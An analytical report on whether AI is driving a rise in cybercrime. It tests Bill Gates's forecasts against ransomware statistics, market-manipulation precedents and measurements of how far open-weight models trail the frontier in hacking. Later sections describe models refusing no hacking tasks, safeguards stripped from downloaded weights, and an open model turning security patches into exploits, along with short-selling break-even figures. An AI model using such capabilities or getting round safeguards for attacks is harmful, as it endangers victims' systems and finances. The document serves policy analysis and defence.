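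Gangs also often remove victims who pay from their lists, so a fall in the payment rate lengthens the lists even if the number of attacks stays the same. Among GuidePoint's negotiation clients, the share who paid fell from 50% to 21% in a year. If that were true of all victims, and gangs named only those who refused, the share named would rise from 50% to 79%. That change alone would lengthen the lists by 58%, and the rest of their growth would reflect a rise in attacks of only about 11%.

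That is probably an extreme case, since GuidePoint's percentages are based on nine payments in 18 cases and about six in 29. With Coveware's rates, the same calculation adds only about 4% to the lists. So most of the increase in named victims probably reflects more attacks, or at least more claimed attacks.

The number of gangs has grown as well. Check Point counted 117 active groups, including 42 that it had never before seen name a victim. The ten busiest groups' share of victims fell from 71% in the first quarter to 49% in the third. Chainalysis had already seen gangs splintering in 2025 and attributed this to police raids that scattered the members of several large groups, though AI could have the same effect by helping newcomers set up on their own. The average price of access to a victim's network also fell, from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, which Chainalysis attributes partly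 to AI and partly to a large supply of stolen passwords.

### Complaints, insurance claims and national counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes figures on the complaints it receives from the public. Most of the reported losses come from fraud, especially fake investments, and only a tiny part comes from ransomware.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 801,000 | 880,000 | 860,000 |
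| Reported losses | $10.3 billion | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Ransomware complaints | 2,385 | 2,825 | 3,156 |

Losses reported to the FBI rose by 61% in two years while complaints rose by 7%, so the average loss grew. AI may have helped some fraudsters write better messages or imitate voices, but Gates had break-ins in mind, and the FBI has very little data on those. Victims reported $12.4 million in ransomware losses for 2024, while Chainalysis traced $892 million in ransoms worldwide that year. Many victims never report, and the FBI's figure leaves out lost business and repair costs.

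Unlike these other counts, insurance claims can show what fraction of a group suffered an attack, because an insurer knows how many policyholders it has. At Coalition, an American cyber insurer, the frequency of claims rose 13% in 2023 and fell 7% in 2024. But insurers can require customers to improve their security, so their policyholders may not include the businesses that AI would put at risk according to the economic argument, such as the dental practice with no security staff.

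Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged 62 incidents "nationally significant" in the year to August 2023, 89 the next year and 204 the year after. The total number of incidents it handled stayed at about 430 over the last two of those years, so either attacks became more serious or officials began to classify more of them as nationally significant. The count also includes espionage by foreign states, which is unrelated to extortion.

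### Where an AI effect could hide

These figures don't rule out a substantial effect from AI. In 2025 gangs claimed 50% more attacks but collected about the same amount, so they earned about a third less per claimed victim. Corsin Carmichael, who runs the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Computing that attackers seemed to be "working harder for diminishing returns". AI may be helping them work harder, and without it their income might have fallen instead of staying flat.

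Police action could also hide an effect of AI, because the total number of attacks stays level if arrests prevent about as many as AI adds. During the record third quarter, Spanish and German police broke up the ransomware group KillSec and arrested three people, including a 16-year-old suspected of being an operator. Dutch police arrested a suspect linked to ShinyHunters, one of the more active data-theft gangs.

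Some attacks don't appear in any count. Several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret were identified when Silent Ransom's internal chats were leaked. Payment and leak-site figures also leave out break-ins that aren't followed by a demand. Hinton describes one attacker who used hundreds of AI agents to hit print-management servers at 395 organisations. That is about a seventh of the number of victims GuidePoint counted on leak sites in a quarter, but those organisations won't appear on leak sites unless someone tries to extort them.

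Even an attack counted in the statistics may show no sign of AI. Arete (2026), an incident response company, found that gangs seemed to be increasingly using AI to find the most valuable material in stolen data. They can do this on their own computers after leaving the victim's network, so the victim's investigators will never see it.

Changes in the kind of attack are more informative, because fewer things could cause them. If the economic argument is right, attackers should shift towards smaller victims. GuidePoint expects this shift, and advises insurers to stop assuming that attackers' limited time protects small firms. But in Coveware's cases the median victim had 750 employees in the second quarter of 2026, 50% more than in the first. A firm with eight employees is unlikely to hire Coveware, so its data could miss a shift towards very small victims. But there is no sign of the shift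 among the mid-sized firms that make up most of its cases.

Criminals also appear to be exploiting software flaws less often, even though the most impressive advances in AI hacking have been in finding and exploiting them. In Sophos's survey, the share of ransomware attacks that began with an exploited flaw fell from 32% to 18%, while malicious email and phishing together accounted for half. Coveware also saw less exploitation in the second quarter of 2026. Many of the attacks Sophos surveyed probably happened before Mythos Preview, and AI may be contributing by writing phishing emails instead. Still, criminals don't yet seem to be using AI to exploit flaws, the skill that most alarmed Gates, on anything like the scale he fears.

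### Percentages that blame AI

News reports often ignore these difficulties and quote a percentage for attacks that used AI. Womack's account of Gates's October interview included the statement that AI-enabled cybercrime "surged 89% in 2025". The figure almost certainly comes from the security company CrowdStrike. In February, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reported the company's warning that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year.

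CrowdStrike's own announcement said that "AI-enabled adversaries" had increased their operations by 89%. If the company counts every operation by a group that uses AI, the figure includes attacks in which AI played no part. For example, if a gang started using a chatbot to translate its ransom notes, all its attacks could be counted. CrowdStrike also tracks government spies, so the total isn't limited to cybercrime. Without the underlying counts, readers can't tell whether operations rose from 100 to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900.

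Three days after the interview, CBS News reported a higher figure in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The 84% is the share of surveyed victims who said that criminals had used AI against them. It is not a share of attacks, because a company that suffered five attacks and suspected AI in one of them could be included. Victims can notice that an email is unusually well written, but they usually can't tell whether a person or AI wrote it.

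Interpol has attributed 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa to AI, and blames AI for a surge in which losses doubled (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*). The same study found that the continent's police forces were badly unprepared for AI (gHale, 2026, *AI Linked to Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa*). Police who lack the training and tools to investigate AI crime will have trouble establishing that it makes up more than half of their cases.

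The best-known figure of this kind is a discredited claim that about 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. It came from a working paper that researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security released in April 2025, based on some 2,800 incidents from 2023 and 2024. That autumn Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, objected that the paper claimed without evidence that nearly every major ransomware group used AI. The paper also included Emotet, malware that had largely disappeared years earlier. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack, was equally dismissive. MIT took the paper off its website in November 2025 and said the researchers were revising it.

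Safe Security sells software for managing cyber risk, so it stood to gain from an alarming result. But MIT's name probably did more to spread the 80% figure. The claim should have looked doubtful from the start, given how little the models of 2023 could do. Even if the figure were true, it would have measured how often attackers used AI, not how much AI helped them.

### Would a significant event every week be new?

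Significant cyber events were already in the news almost every week before AI could hack, so Gates's December forecast of one every week is harder to test than it looks.

The think tank CSIS has kept a public list of significant cyber incidents since 2006. It covers attacks on governments and on defence and technology companies, as well as economic crimes that cost more than a million dollars. Its entries for May 2021 include the ransomware attacks on Ireland's health service, on JBS, the world's largest meat company, and on Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The list gives only the month of each incident, but news reports from that spring show which week each attack happened.

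| Week in 2021 | An event in the news |
|---|---|
| May 3–9 | Colonial Pipeline shuts down |
| May 10–16 | Ireland's health service switches off its computers |
| May 17–23 | Air India discloses a breach affecting 4.5 million passengers |
| May 24–30 | Ransomware hits JBS |
| May 31–June 6 | Fujifilm shuts down part of its network after an attack |
| June 7–13 | Electronic Arts confirms the theft of game source code |

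That was an unusually bad spring, so six weeks in a row don't prove that every week of 2021 had an event. The British counts are more useful for estimating an average rate. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ a week, the expected share of weeks without one is e^(−λ). At 62 incidents a year, λ is about 1.2, and Britain would have about 16 weeks without an incident. At 89 it would have nine, and at 204 only one. Real incidents tend to cluster, which leaves more weeks without one, and some never reach the press. But Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so hardly any week in 2024 can have passed without an event of this kind somewhere in the world.

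Gates will therefore probably be right, but this will mean little because his forecast, as Bragg reported it, doesn't define "significant" and would probably come true even without further progress in AI.

A stricter version would count only attacks that meet the earlier size test, for instance by causing $100 million in losses. Someone would first have to count how many attacks met it in each year from 2021 to 2024. If the average was ten a year, only about one week in six would contain one, so a run of such weeks would be unusual. Twenty or more in the twelve months to October 2027 would be very hard to explain by chance, which would produce that many in a year less than once in 200 years.

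A doubling could still have other causes, as the jump in Britain's count from 89 to 204 suggests. To confirm Gates's claim about criminals and unprotected models, investigators would also have to find that in about ten of those twenty cases, a model did work the attackers could not have done themselves.

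## Attacks meant to move markets

About four in five extortion victims now refuse to pay, so gangs would welcome a way to profit that doesn't need the victim's agreement. Gates mentioned disrupting a company's systems and profiting from the effect on share prices or bets. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case from 2025 or 2026 in which criminals used AI to do this. But hackers have long tried to make money on markets, and their profits have depended on their method.

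Some attackers steal company news and trade on it before it becomes public. Others spread false news and trade on the reaction. Still others bet against a company or exchange and then damage it, which is closest to what Gates described.

### Stealing news early

In the most profitable cases on record, hackers stole information without damaging anyone's systems. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers in Ukraine broke into the press-release distributors Business Wire, Marketwired and PR Newswire and copied more than 100,000 announcements before publication. Traders sent the hackers lists of the companies whose results they wanted. When US authorities brought the first charges in August 2015, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put the profits at more than $100 million. A jury convicted two of the traders in 2018, and one of them, the former hedge fund manager Vitaly Korchevsky, received a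 five-year sentence. One of the hackers, Vadym Iermolovych, pleaded guilty in 2016, but the two charged in August 2015 remained at large. In 2019 prosecutors charged one of those two again, over a break-in at the SEC's filing system that had earned traders about $4 million.

Vladislav Klyushin, who owned a Moscow technology company, ran a similar scheme from 2018 to 2020. His group used stolen passwords to enter two firms that help companies file their financial reports, read the results early and made about $93 million. Swiss police arrested Klyushin in 2021. An American judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $34 million, but the United States released him in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

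This method suits criminals because they know which way the price should move and can repeat the trade with hundreds of companies, so one bad guess hardly matters. The harm is hard to see because it falls on the investors on the other side of each trade. Even a large AI-assisted version would not fit Gates's forecast well, since he was describing the danger people would see most dramatically.

### Spreading false news

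On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US shares fell by about 1%, losing $136 billion in market value, and recovered within minutes. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility. American prosecutors charged two of its alleged members in 2016. They accused one of hacking companies to extort money, but did not accuse either of trading on the hoax.

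In August 2000, Mark Jakob made about $240,000 from a hoax that drove down a company's share price. He was losing money on a short position in the technology company Emulex, and sent out a fake press release saying that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. The shares fell by more than 60% before trading stopped. The FBI arrested Jakob within a week, and he was sentenced to 44 months in prison.

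In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently AI-generated, spread on social media and may have moved stock prices. The S&P 500 index of large US companies dipped by about 0.3% for a few minutes. Nobody has shown that the image's creator traded on the dip. It was smaller than the one in 2013, perhaps because a false report from a trusted account is more convincing than a picture from a stranger. If so, criminals gain more from breaking into a trusted account than from making a more realistic fake.

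### Damaging a company after betting against it

The ransomware gang DarkSide tried to turn this into a service in April 2021. It announced on its website that when a listed company refused to pay, the gang was "ready to provide information before the publication" so that traders could profit from the fall in the company's share price, as quoted in SC Magazine's *Ransomware gang offers traders inside scoop on attack victims*. DarkSide could have charged for the tip without investing any of its own money. The offer also put more pressure on victims to pay.

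There is no public evidence that a trader accepted the offer. In The Record's *Ransomware gang wants to short the stock price of their victims*, the security researcher Allan Liska doubted the idea would work, because ransomware had caused only small, brief falls in share prices. The article added that regulators would probably investigate any large short position. Less than three weeks after the offer, DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which is privately owned and had no shares to short, and collected a ransom of about $4.4 million.

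The clearest case of sabotage for a trading profit was an attack on the German football club Borussia Dortmund in April 2017. A man bought options that would pay out if the club's shares fell, then set off explosives beside the team's bus. He had placed some of the trades through the internet connection at the team's hotel, which helped investigators find him. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for attempted murder.

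Attacking an exchange can also keep a short seller from profiting, because nobody can close a position while the exchange is shut. In August 2020, a flood of junk internet traffic repeatedly halted trading on New Zealand's stock exchange over four days, so a short seller would have gained little from it. The attack resembled a wave of extortion attempts against financial companies at the time.

### How far prices fall

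Researchers measure a breach's effect on a company's share price with an *event study*. They estimate how the shares would have moved without the breach, given the rest of the market, and subtract that from the actual movement around the day of the announcement.

Cyberattacks have small average effects on the target company's market value. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that breached companies lost about 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found a fall of roughly 1% over three days when attackers had taken customers' financial information, and no clear fall otherwise.

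Some companies do much worse. Shares in Equifax, the American credit agency, fell about 14% in a day after it disclosed its 2017 breach. SolarWinds shares fell about 17% in December 2020, on the first day of trading after news that Russian spies had used its software to reach its customers. But a gang would have to know in advance which victim's shares would fall this much.

An attacker might move a share price more by exposing an attack that the victim had hidden. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne found that share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of an attack that the company disclosed itself, and by about 3.6% when the company hid the attack and it came out later. Part of the gap may arise because companies have more reason to hide severe attacks. It still suggests that DarkSide's threat was more serious for a company that hoped to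 keep its breach secret.

Some people seem to trade on knowledge of breaches before they become public. Mitts and Talley (2019), in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, compared hacked companies with similar companies and found unusually heavy trading in the hacked companies' *put options*, which gain value when a share price falls. The traders weren't necessarily the hackers, because employees also learn of breaches early. Jun Ying, an Equifax executive, sold his shares before the company announced its breach, avoided a loss of about $117,000 and went to prison for four months.

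### What a short position would earn

Suppose a gang has already broken into a listed company and can either demand a ransom or bet against the shares. Before fees, a short position earns

gain = *V* × *d*

where *V* is the value of the shares sold short and *d* is the fall in their price. For the ransom, take Coveware's median payment of $400,000 and assume that 20% of victims pay. The demand is then worth $80,000 on average.

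The table shows how large a position the gang would need to match those sums. It also shows the chance that the trade loses money because the shares rise for unrelated reasons. That chance is calculated assuming that the gang holds the position for three days and that the shares typically move 2% a day without an attack (a standard deviation of 2%).

| Fall caused by the attack | Position that earns $80,000 | Position that earns $400,000 | Chance of losing money |
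|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $8 million | $40 million | 39% |
| 5% | $1.6 million | $8 million | 7% |
| 15% | $530,000 | $2.7 million | Almost none |

Short selling is a poor business if the share price falls by a typical 1%. US rules generally require a short seller to put up half the value of the position, so the gang would need $4 million of its own to match the $80,000 it could expect from a ransom, and it would lose money in about two attempts out of five. The newcomers who paid $777 to join LockBit could not have afforded this. A listed company might also pay far more than $400,000, which would make the ransom even more attractive.

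The scheme becomes profitable when the gang has a few million dollars and good reason to expect the price to fall by 5% or more. Put options need less money up front, but they can expire worthless if the price falls too little, and investigators look for bursts of buying just before an attack.

A gang could try both extortion and short selling, but the two conflict because a victim pays partly to keep the attack quiet, while a short seller needs the market to hear about it. DarkSide's answer was to sell its tips only after a victim had refused to pay. The tips might not have fetched much, though. A trader who shorts $1 million of shares that then fall 1% makes $10,000 before paying the gang, and risks prison.

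A hoax that moves the whole market needs less capital. S&P 500 futures usually require a deposit of well under a tenth of the position, and they trade in such volume that a $40 million bet against the index would not stand out by its size. If the market fell by 1%, as it did in 2013, that bet would earn up to $400,000, as much as the median ransom, though the trader would have only a few minutes to take the profit.

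### What AI could and could not make cheaper

AI could help most with stealing unpublished news. Klyushin's group needed a skilled intruder, and American prosecutors said one of its members was a former Russian military intelligence officer. A model that can take over a simulated company network could do some of that person's work. It could also read thousands of stolen drafts in the short time before publication and pick out the ones most likely to move a price.

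AI makes it cheaper to fake the image, voice or document behind a hoax, and it can run many accounts that repeat the story. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) that models can produce "artificial market narratives at scale" and that coordinated disinformation could worsen herd behaviour when markets are already under stress. They cite no case of someone profiting this way.

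AI could also make it easier to bet against a company without attacking it. In August 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which shorted the shares and then published a report. The shares fell by about 5% that day, and MedSec's pay depended partly on the trade. US regulators later confirmed that some of the devices were vulnerable. Models that lower the cost of finding flaws could make such reports more common, though they are not the crime Gates was describing.

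An attacker still needs capital to trade with. Prosecutors said Klyushin and his investors started with about $9 million. A trader also usually needs a brokerage account in someone's name, and regulators can later ask who bet against a company just before bad news. At Klyushin's trial, a government expert put the odds of his group's trading pattern arising by chance at less than one in a trillion. Surveillance is probably less reliable than these convictions suggest, because traders careful enough to evade it are never prosecuted, and nobody has explained all the trading that Mitts and Talley found.

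Criminals can get around the account problem by using other people's accounts. In the first half of 2025, thieves took over thousands of online brokerage accounts in Japan and used them to buy thinly traded shares, apparently to sell their own holdings at inflated prices. Japan's financial regulator counted more than $3 billion of unauthorised trades, which is the value of the shares bought and sold, not the thieves' profit. The thieves got in with phishing messages and password-stealing software. AI may have helped write the messages, but the regulator's figures don't show that it did.

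An attacker could also avoid being identified by using cryptocurrency, since some exchanges and betting sites let people trade or bet from a wallet with no name attached. The attacker could bet on an event and then cause it, which may be what Gates meant if *stavki*, the word in Antipov's account, refers to bets. But a bet can't pay more than other people are willing to stake, and a sudden large bet on an obscure outage would attract attention.

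### Warnings about the financial system

Central banks issued many warnings about AI-enabled attacks in 2026, but these focused mainly on whether banks and payments would keep working, not on who might profit from a fall in prices. An attacker who wants a trading profit, unlike one who wants to cause a crisis, needs the market to stay open and the broker to pay.

Adrian and colleagues argue that the main danger to finance is scale, not new kinds of attack. Banks share cloud providers, operating systems and open-source software, so an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to use it against many of them at once. They cite as precedents faults that interrupted the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025. These faults show that an interruption can spread to other parts of the financial system, but neither was an attack, so they aren't evidence that criminals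 could cause one. The paper also repeats CrowdStrike's ambiguous 89% figure.

The European Systemic Risk Board watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its paper *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) sets out three hypothetical scenarios that distinguish between attackers. In the mildest, criminals use frontier models to steal from or extort small banks and cryptocurrency firms. Some crypto firms go bankrupt, one bank fails, and nervous customers move their money to larger banks, but the wider system copes. In another scenario, foreign intelligence services spy on large banks.

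Only the third scenario leads to a systemic crisis, in which a government attacks payment and settlement systems, spreads disinformation, and leaks its model so that criminals join in. None of the scenarios includes a short seller. The ESRB attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so they are a guide to what officials are planning for, not a forecast. They also imply that ordinary extortion, Gates's main worry, could do great damage without threatening the financial system.

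At least one of the warnings touched on trading. In May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury said that malicious use of frontier AI could increase risks to "market integrity" as well as financial stability, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*.

Central banks' warnings grew stronger during the year. By July the Bank of England saw "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational vulnerabilities", as quoted in AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). In November Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

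Actual incidents have been less alarming. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that malicious acts caused a fairly small share of major incidents at euro area banks, and that about one incident in five began with an outside provider. The provider figure gives some support to the IMF's concern about shared suppliers, but most of the serious disruption still came from ordinary failures. Past incidents can't rule out a worse attack with newer models, and supervisors have to prepare for one.

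Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test of how firms handle disruption. The Bank also planned an exercise for December 2026 in which financial authorities would practise responding to several AI-related incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

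The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (May 2026) gave two reasons why the danger was still limited. Banks' specialised software is harder to attack than open-source code because outsiders can't read it, and the most capable models were not yet widely available. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly. GPT-6 Astra's later success at reverse engineering suggests that the first has already weakened, though an attacker would still need to get a bank's program files, which are usually kept on its own computers or its suppliers'.

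## Access to capable models without safeguards

The IMF's other reason for calm, that few people could use the most capable models, holds only until someone publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download. Gates's diagnosis depends on the same point. He blamed a combination of bad people, missing safeguards and the latest models, but in late 2026 criminals couldn't easily get the latest models without safeguards. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2 ran on their developers' servers, behind filters and account checks. The best downloadable models, which criminals could use without safeguards, were some months behind.

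How reassuring this is depends on the length of the delay and on whether an older model is good enough for the job.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days, or about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

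The delay seems to be longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 16, 2026) bases its estimate on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind the estimate. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

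The estimates of three months and six or seven months differ partly because of the choice of dates. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, and counting from then would give a lag of four or five months. General ability can also be a poor guide to hacking ability. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out. It scored 32.2% on hacking in a joint British and American government test in July, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

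AISI has tracked the gap for longer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and almost seven on cyber ranges. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned at the time that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

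AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December the open-weight Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Kimi's weights were released about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and ranges | 4 to 7 months |
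| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on three ranges | About 5 months when the weights came out |

The gap also varies by skill. In Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%). It was well behind at building exploits, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78%. It also trailed Mythos Preview, a model from April, which scored 69%.

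Any of these estimates could be somewhat wrong in either direction. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks across many abilities, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. But AISI made no special effort in its July tests to get the best out of the open models, whereas a gang might. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the defence consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testing models in isolation understates the danger because much depends on the tools and software around them.

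### When criminals get a given ability

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability between January and April 2027. That leaves at least six months of the period Gates's October forecast covers. The estimate depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights, which they could stop doing at any time.

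AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six or seven months behind the frontier can handle tasks only about 35% to 40% as long as the best models can. That is a handicap when attacking a bank whose defenders use frontier models themselves. It makes much less difference when attacking a dental practice that hasn't changed its defences in three years, because the risk to the practice depends on how good the attacker's model is in absolute terms, and that keeps rising however far ahead the frontier gets.

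So Gates's argument doesn't require "the latest models", as he specified. Most of the misuse Anthropic described in September involved models weaker than its best, and a model that matches the frontier of last June is probably good enough for many of the victims in the economic argument. Open models are also already useful for exploits. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

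Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, though in many cases there was little to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. For its December comparison, AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but tested Kimi as Moonshot supplied it, and Kimi also refused nothing, Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

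Running a private copy is harder than downloading one. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, a model that size needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly a hundred times what a good gaming graphics card holds. A gang would have to rent specialised servers or pay a hosting company to run the model, and the hosting company could in principle notice what the gang was doing. An established gang can afford the servers, but many newcomers probably can't. They might not have to wait long, though. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated on its research page *Open-weight models* that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's general performance within a year.

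The computing itself is cheap. At Anthropic's list prices, a range attempt of 100 million tokens would have cost $800 to $4,000, but AISI put the cost at roughly $85 for two older Claude models and $46 for GLM-5.2, probably because an agent reads the same text many times and developers charge much less for repeated text. Faisal puts the cost of a successful run with Kimi at about $42.

At these prices, an attempt can cost much less than the $2,000 in the earlier break-even example. If a gang bought access to a network at the 2026 average of $439 and spent $42 on the model, it would break even at the earlier odds on a ransom of about $19,000. This figure excludes the crew's time, the ransomware group's share, laundering and the risk of prison. Those now make up nearly all of the cost of an attack, so cheaper models can't reduce it much further.

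### What Moonshot left out of training

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing it by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The company didn't want the release to extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

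| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, probably because most of a model's skill at exploiting software comes from its skill at writing and understanding software, which Moonshot wanted to improve. On a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Astra.

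Moonshot can fairly say that its model scored below one that criminals could already download, so on this test the release gave them nothing new. On AISI's ranges, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, so even after the cuts it extended what open-weight models can do in long attacks. Moonshot's figures also don't show whether someone could reverse the cuts with further training.

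The experiment is still useful evidence that a developer can lower a dangerous skill somewhat before release, apparently without ruining the product. But if leaving out the obvious material removes only a sixth of the gain, a developer who publishes a first-rate coding model will probably also be publishing a capable hacking model.

### Accounts and stolen weights

Most of the documented criminals, including the extortionist who used Claude, used closed models through ordinary accounts. For a gang, an account is cheap, needs no servers and gives access to a better model. But the provider can ban the gang and has a record of everything it typed, and forum users have found the filters a real nuisance.

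Known cases probably overstate the importance of accounts, because gangs that run private copies of models are harder to catch. But there is little evidence of such gangs. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An open-source agent is software that directs a model, though, and that model can be closed. Booz Allen attributes what seems to be the same campaign to suspected Chinese state actors, so it isn't an example of crime for profit.

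Criminals can switch between the two routes. If Anthropic and OpenAI tighten their account checks, some criminals will move to open-weight models, and they will give up less capability by moving as those models close the gap with commercial ones. Restricting open-weight models would push others back towards commercial accounts, where someone can at least catch them.

Stealing a model's weights is the only route that would give criminals exactly the combination Gates described. No gang is known to have stolen a frontier model and used it for extortion. In the nearest precedent, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta had already given copies to many outsiders, while Anthropic and OpenAI have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights. A foreign intelligence service is a likelier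 thief than a ransomware crew, and it would normally want to keep the model to itself. Theft is therefore unlikely to be the cause of a wave of crime within a year, but a single theft followed by a leak would immediately eliminate criminals' lag behind the frontier.

### What Gates wants Congress to do

In the Klein interview, as Constantin reported it, Gates called for a layer of safeguards and monitoring in every AI model. Open models could stay free, and people could still customise them, but only on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place.

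According to *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now* (Fried, 2026), the letter to Congress proposes prohibiting the release of "sufficiently powerful" models in forms that let people remove the safeguards, and giving federal regulators the power to enforce the restriction. Developers could still publish the weights of weaker models. Customers could adapt the restricted models through a monitored service but couldn't download them, so these models would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

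Neither account of the proposal specifies the threshold, which would determine most of the proposal's effect. A threshold set at the ability of Mythos Preview would already cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, while one set at Astra's would cover no open model yet but might cover several by the spring. If the threshold stays fixed as models improve, it will eventually cover every open model worth using, but if it rises with the frontier, it will allow the release of models that can do what worried Gates. A sensible threshold would probably depend on how well ordinary organisations can withstand attacks that use a given ability, which nobody currently measures well.

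The letter also proposes that developers of the most advanced models give the government their safety evaluations before release, covering biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and report serious incidents in a standard form (The News International, *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US*, 2026). *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) lists the letter's other steps, which include investment in AI-powered defences against cyberattacks and a central federal body to coordinate AI policy.

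Evidence on AI crime is limited because outsiders learn about misuse only when a company decides to publish it. Reporting in a standard form would help by letting them count cases across developers and track the numbers over time, but it would not reveal anything about gangs that run their own copies of a model.

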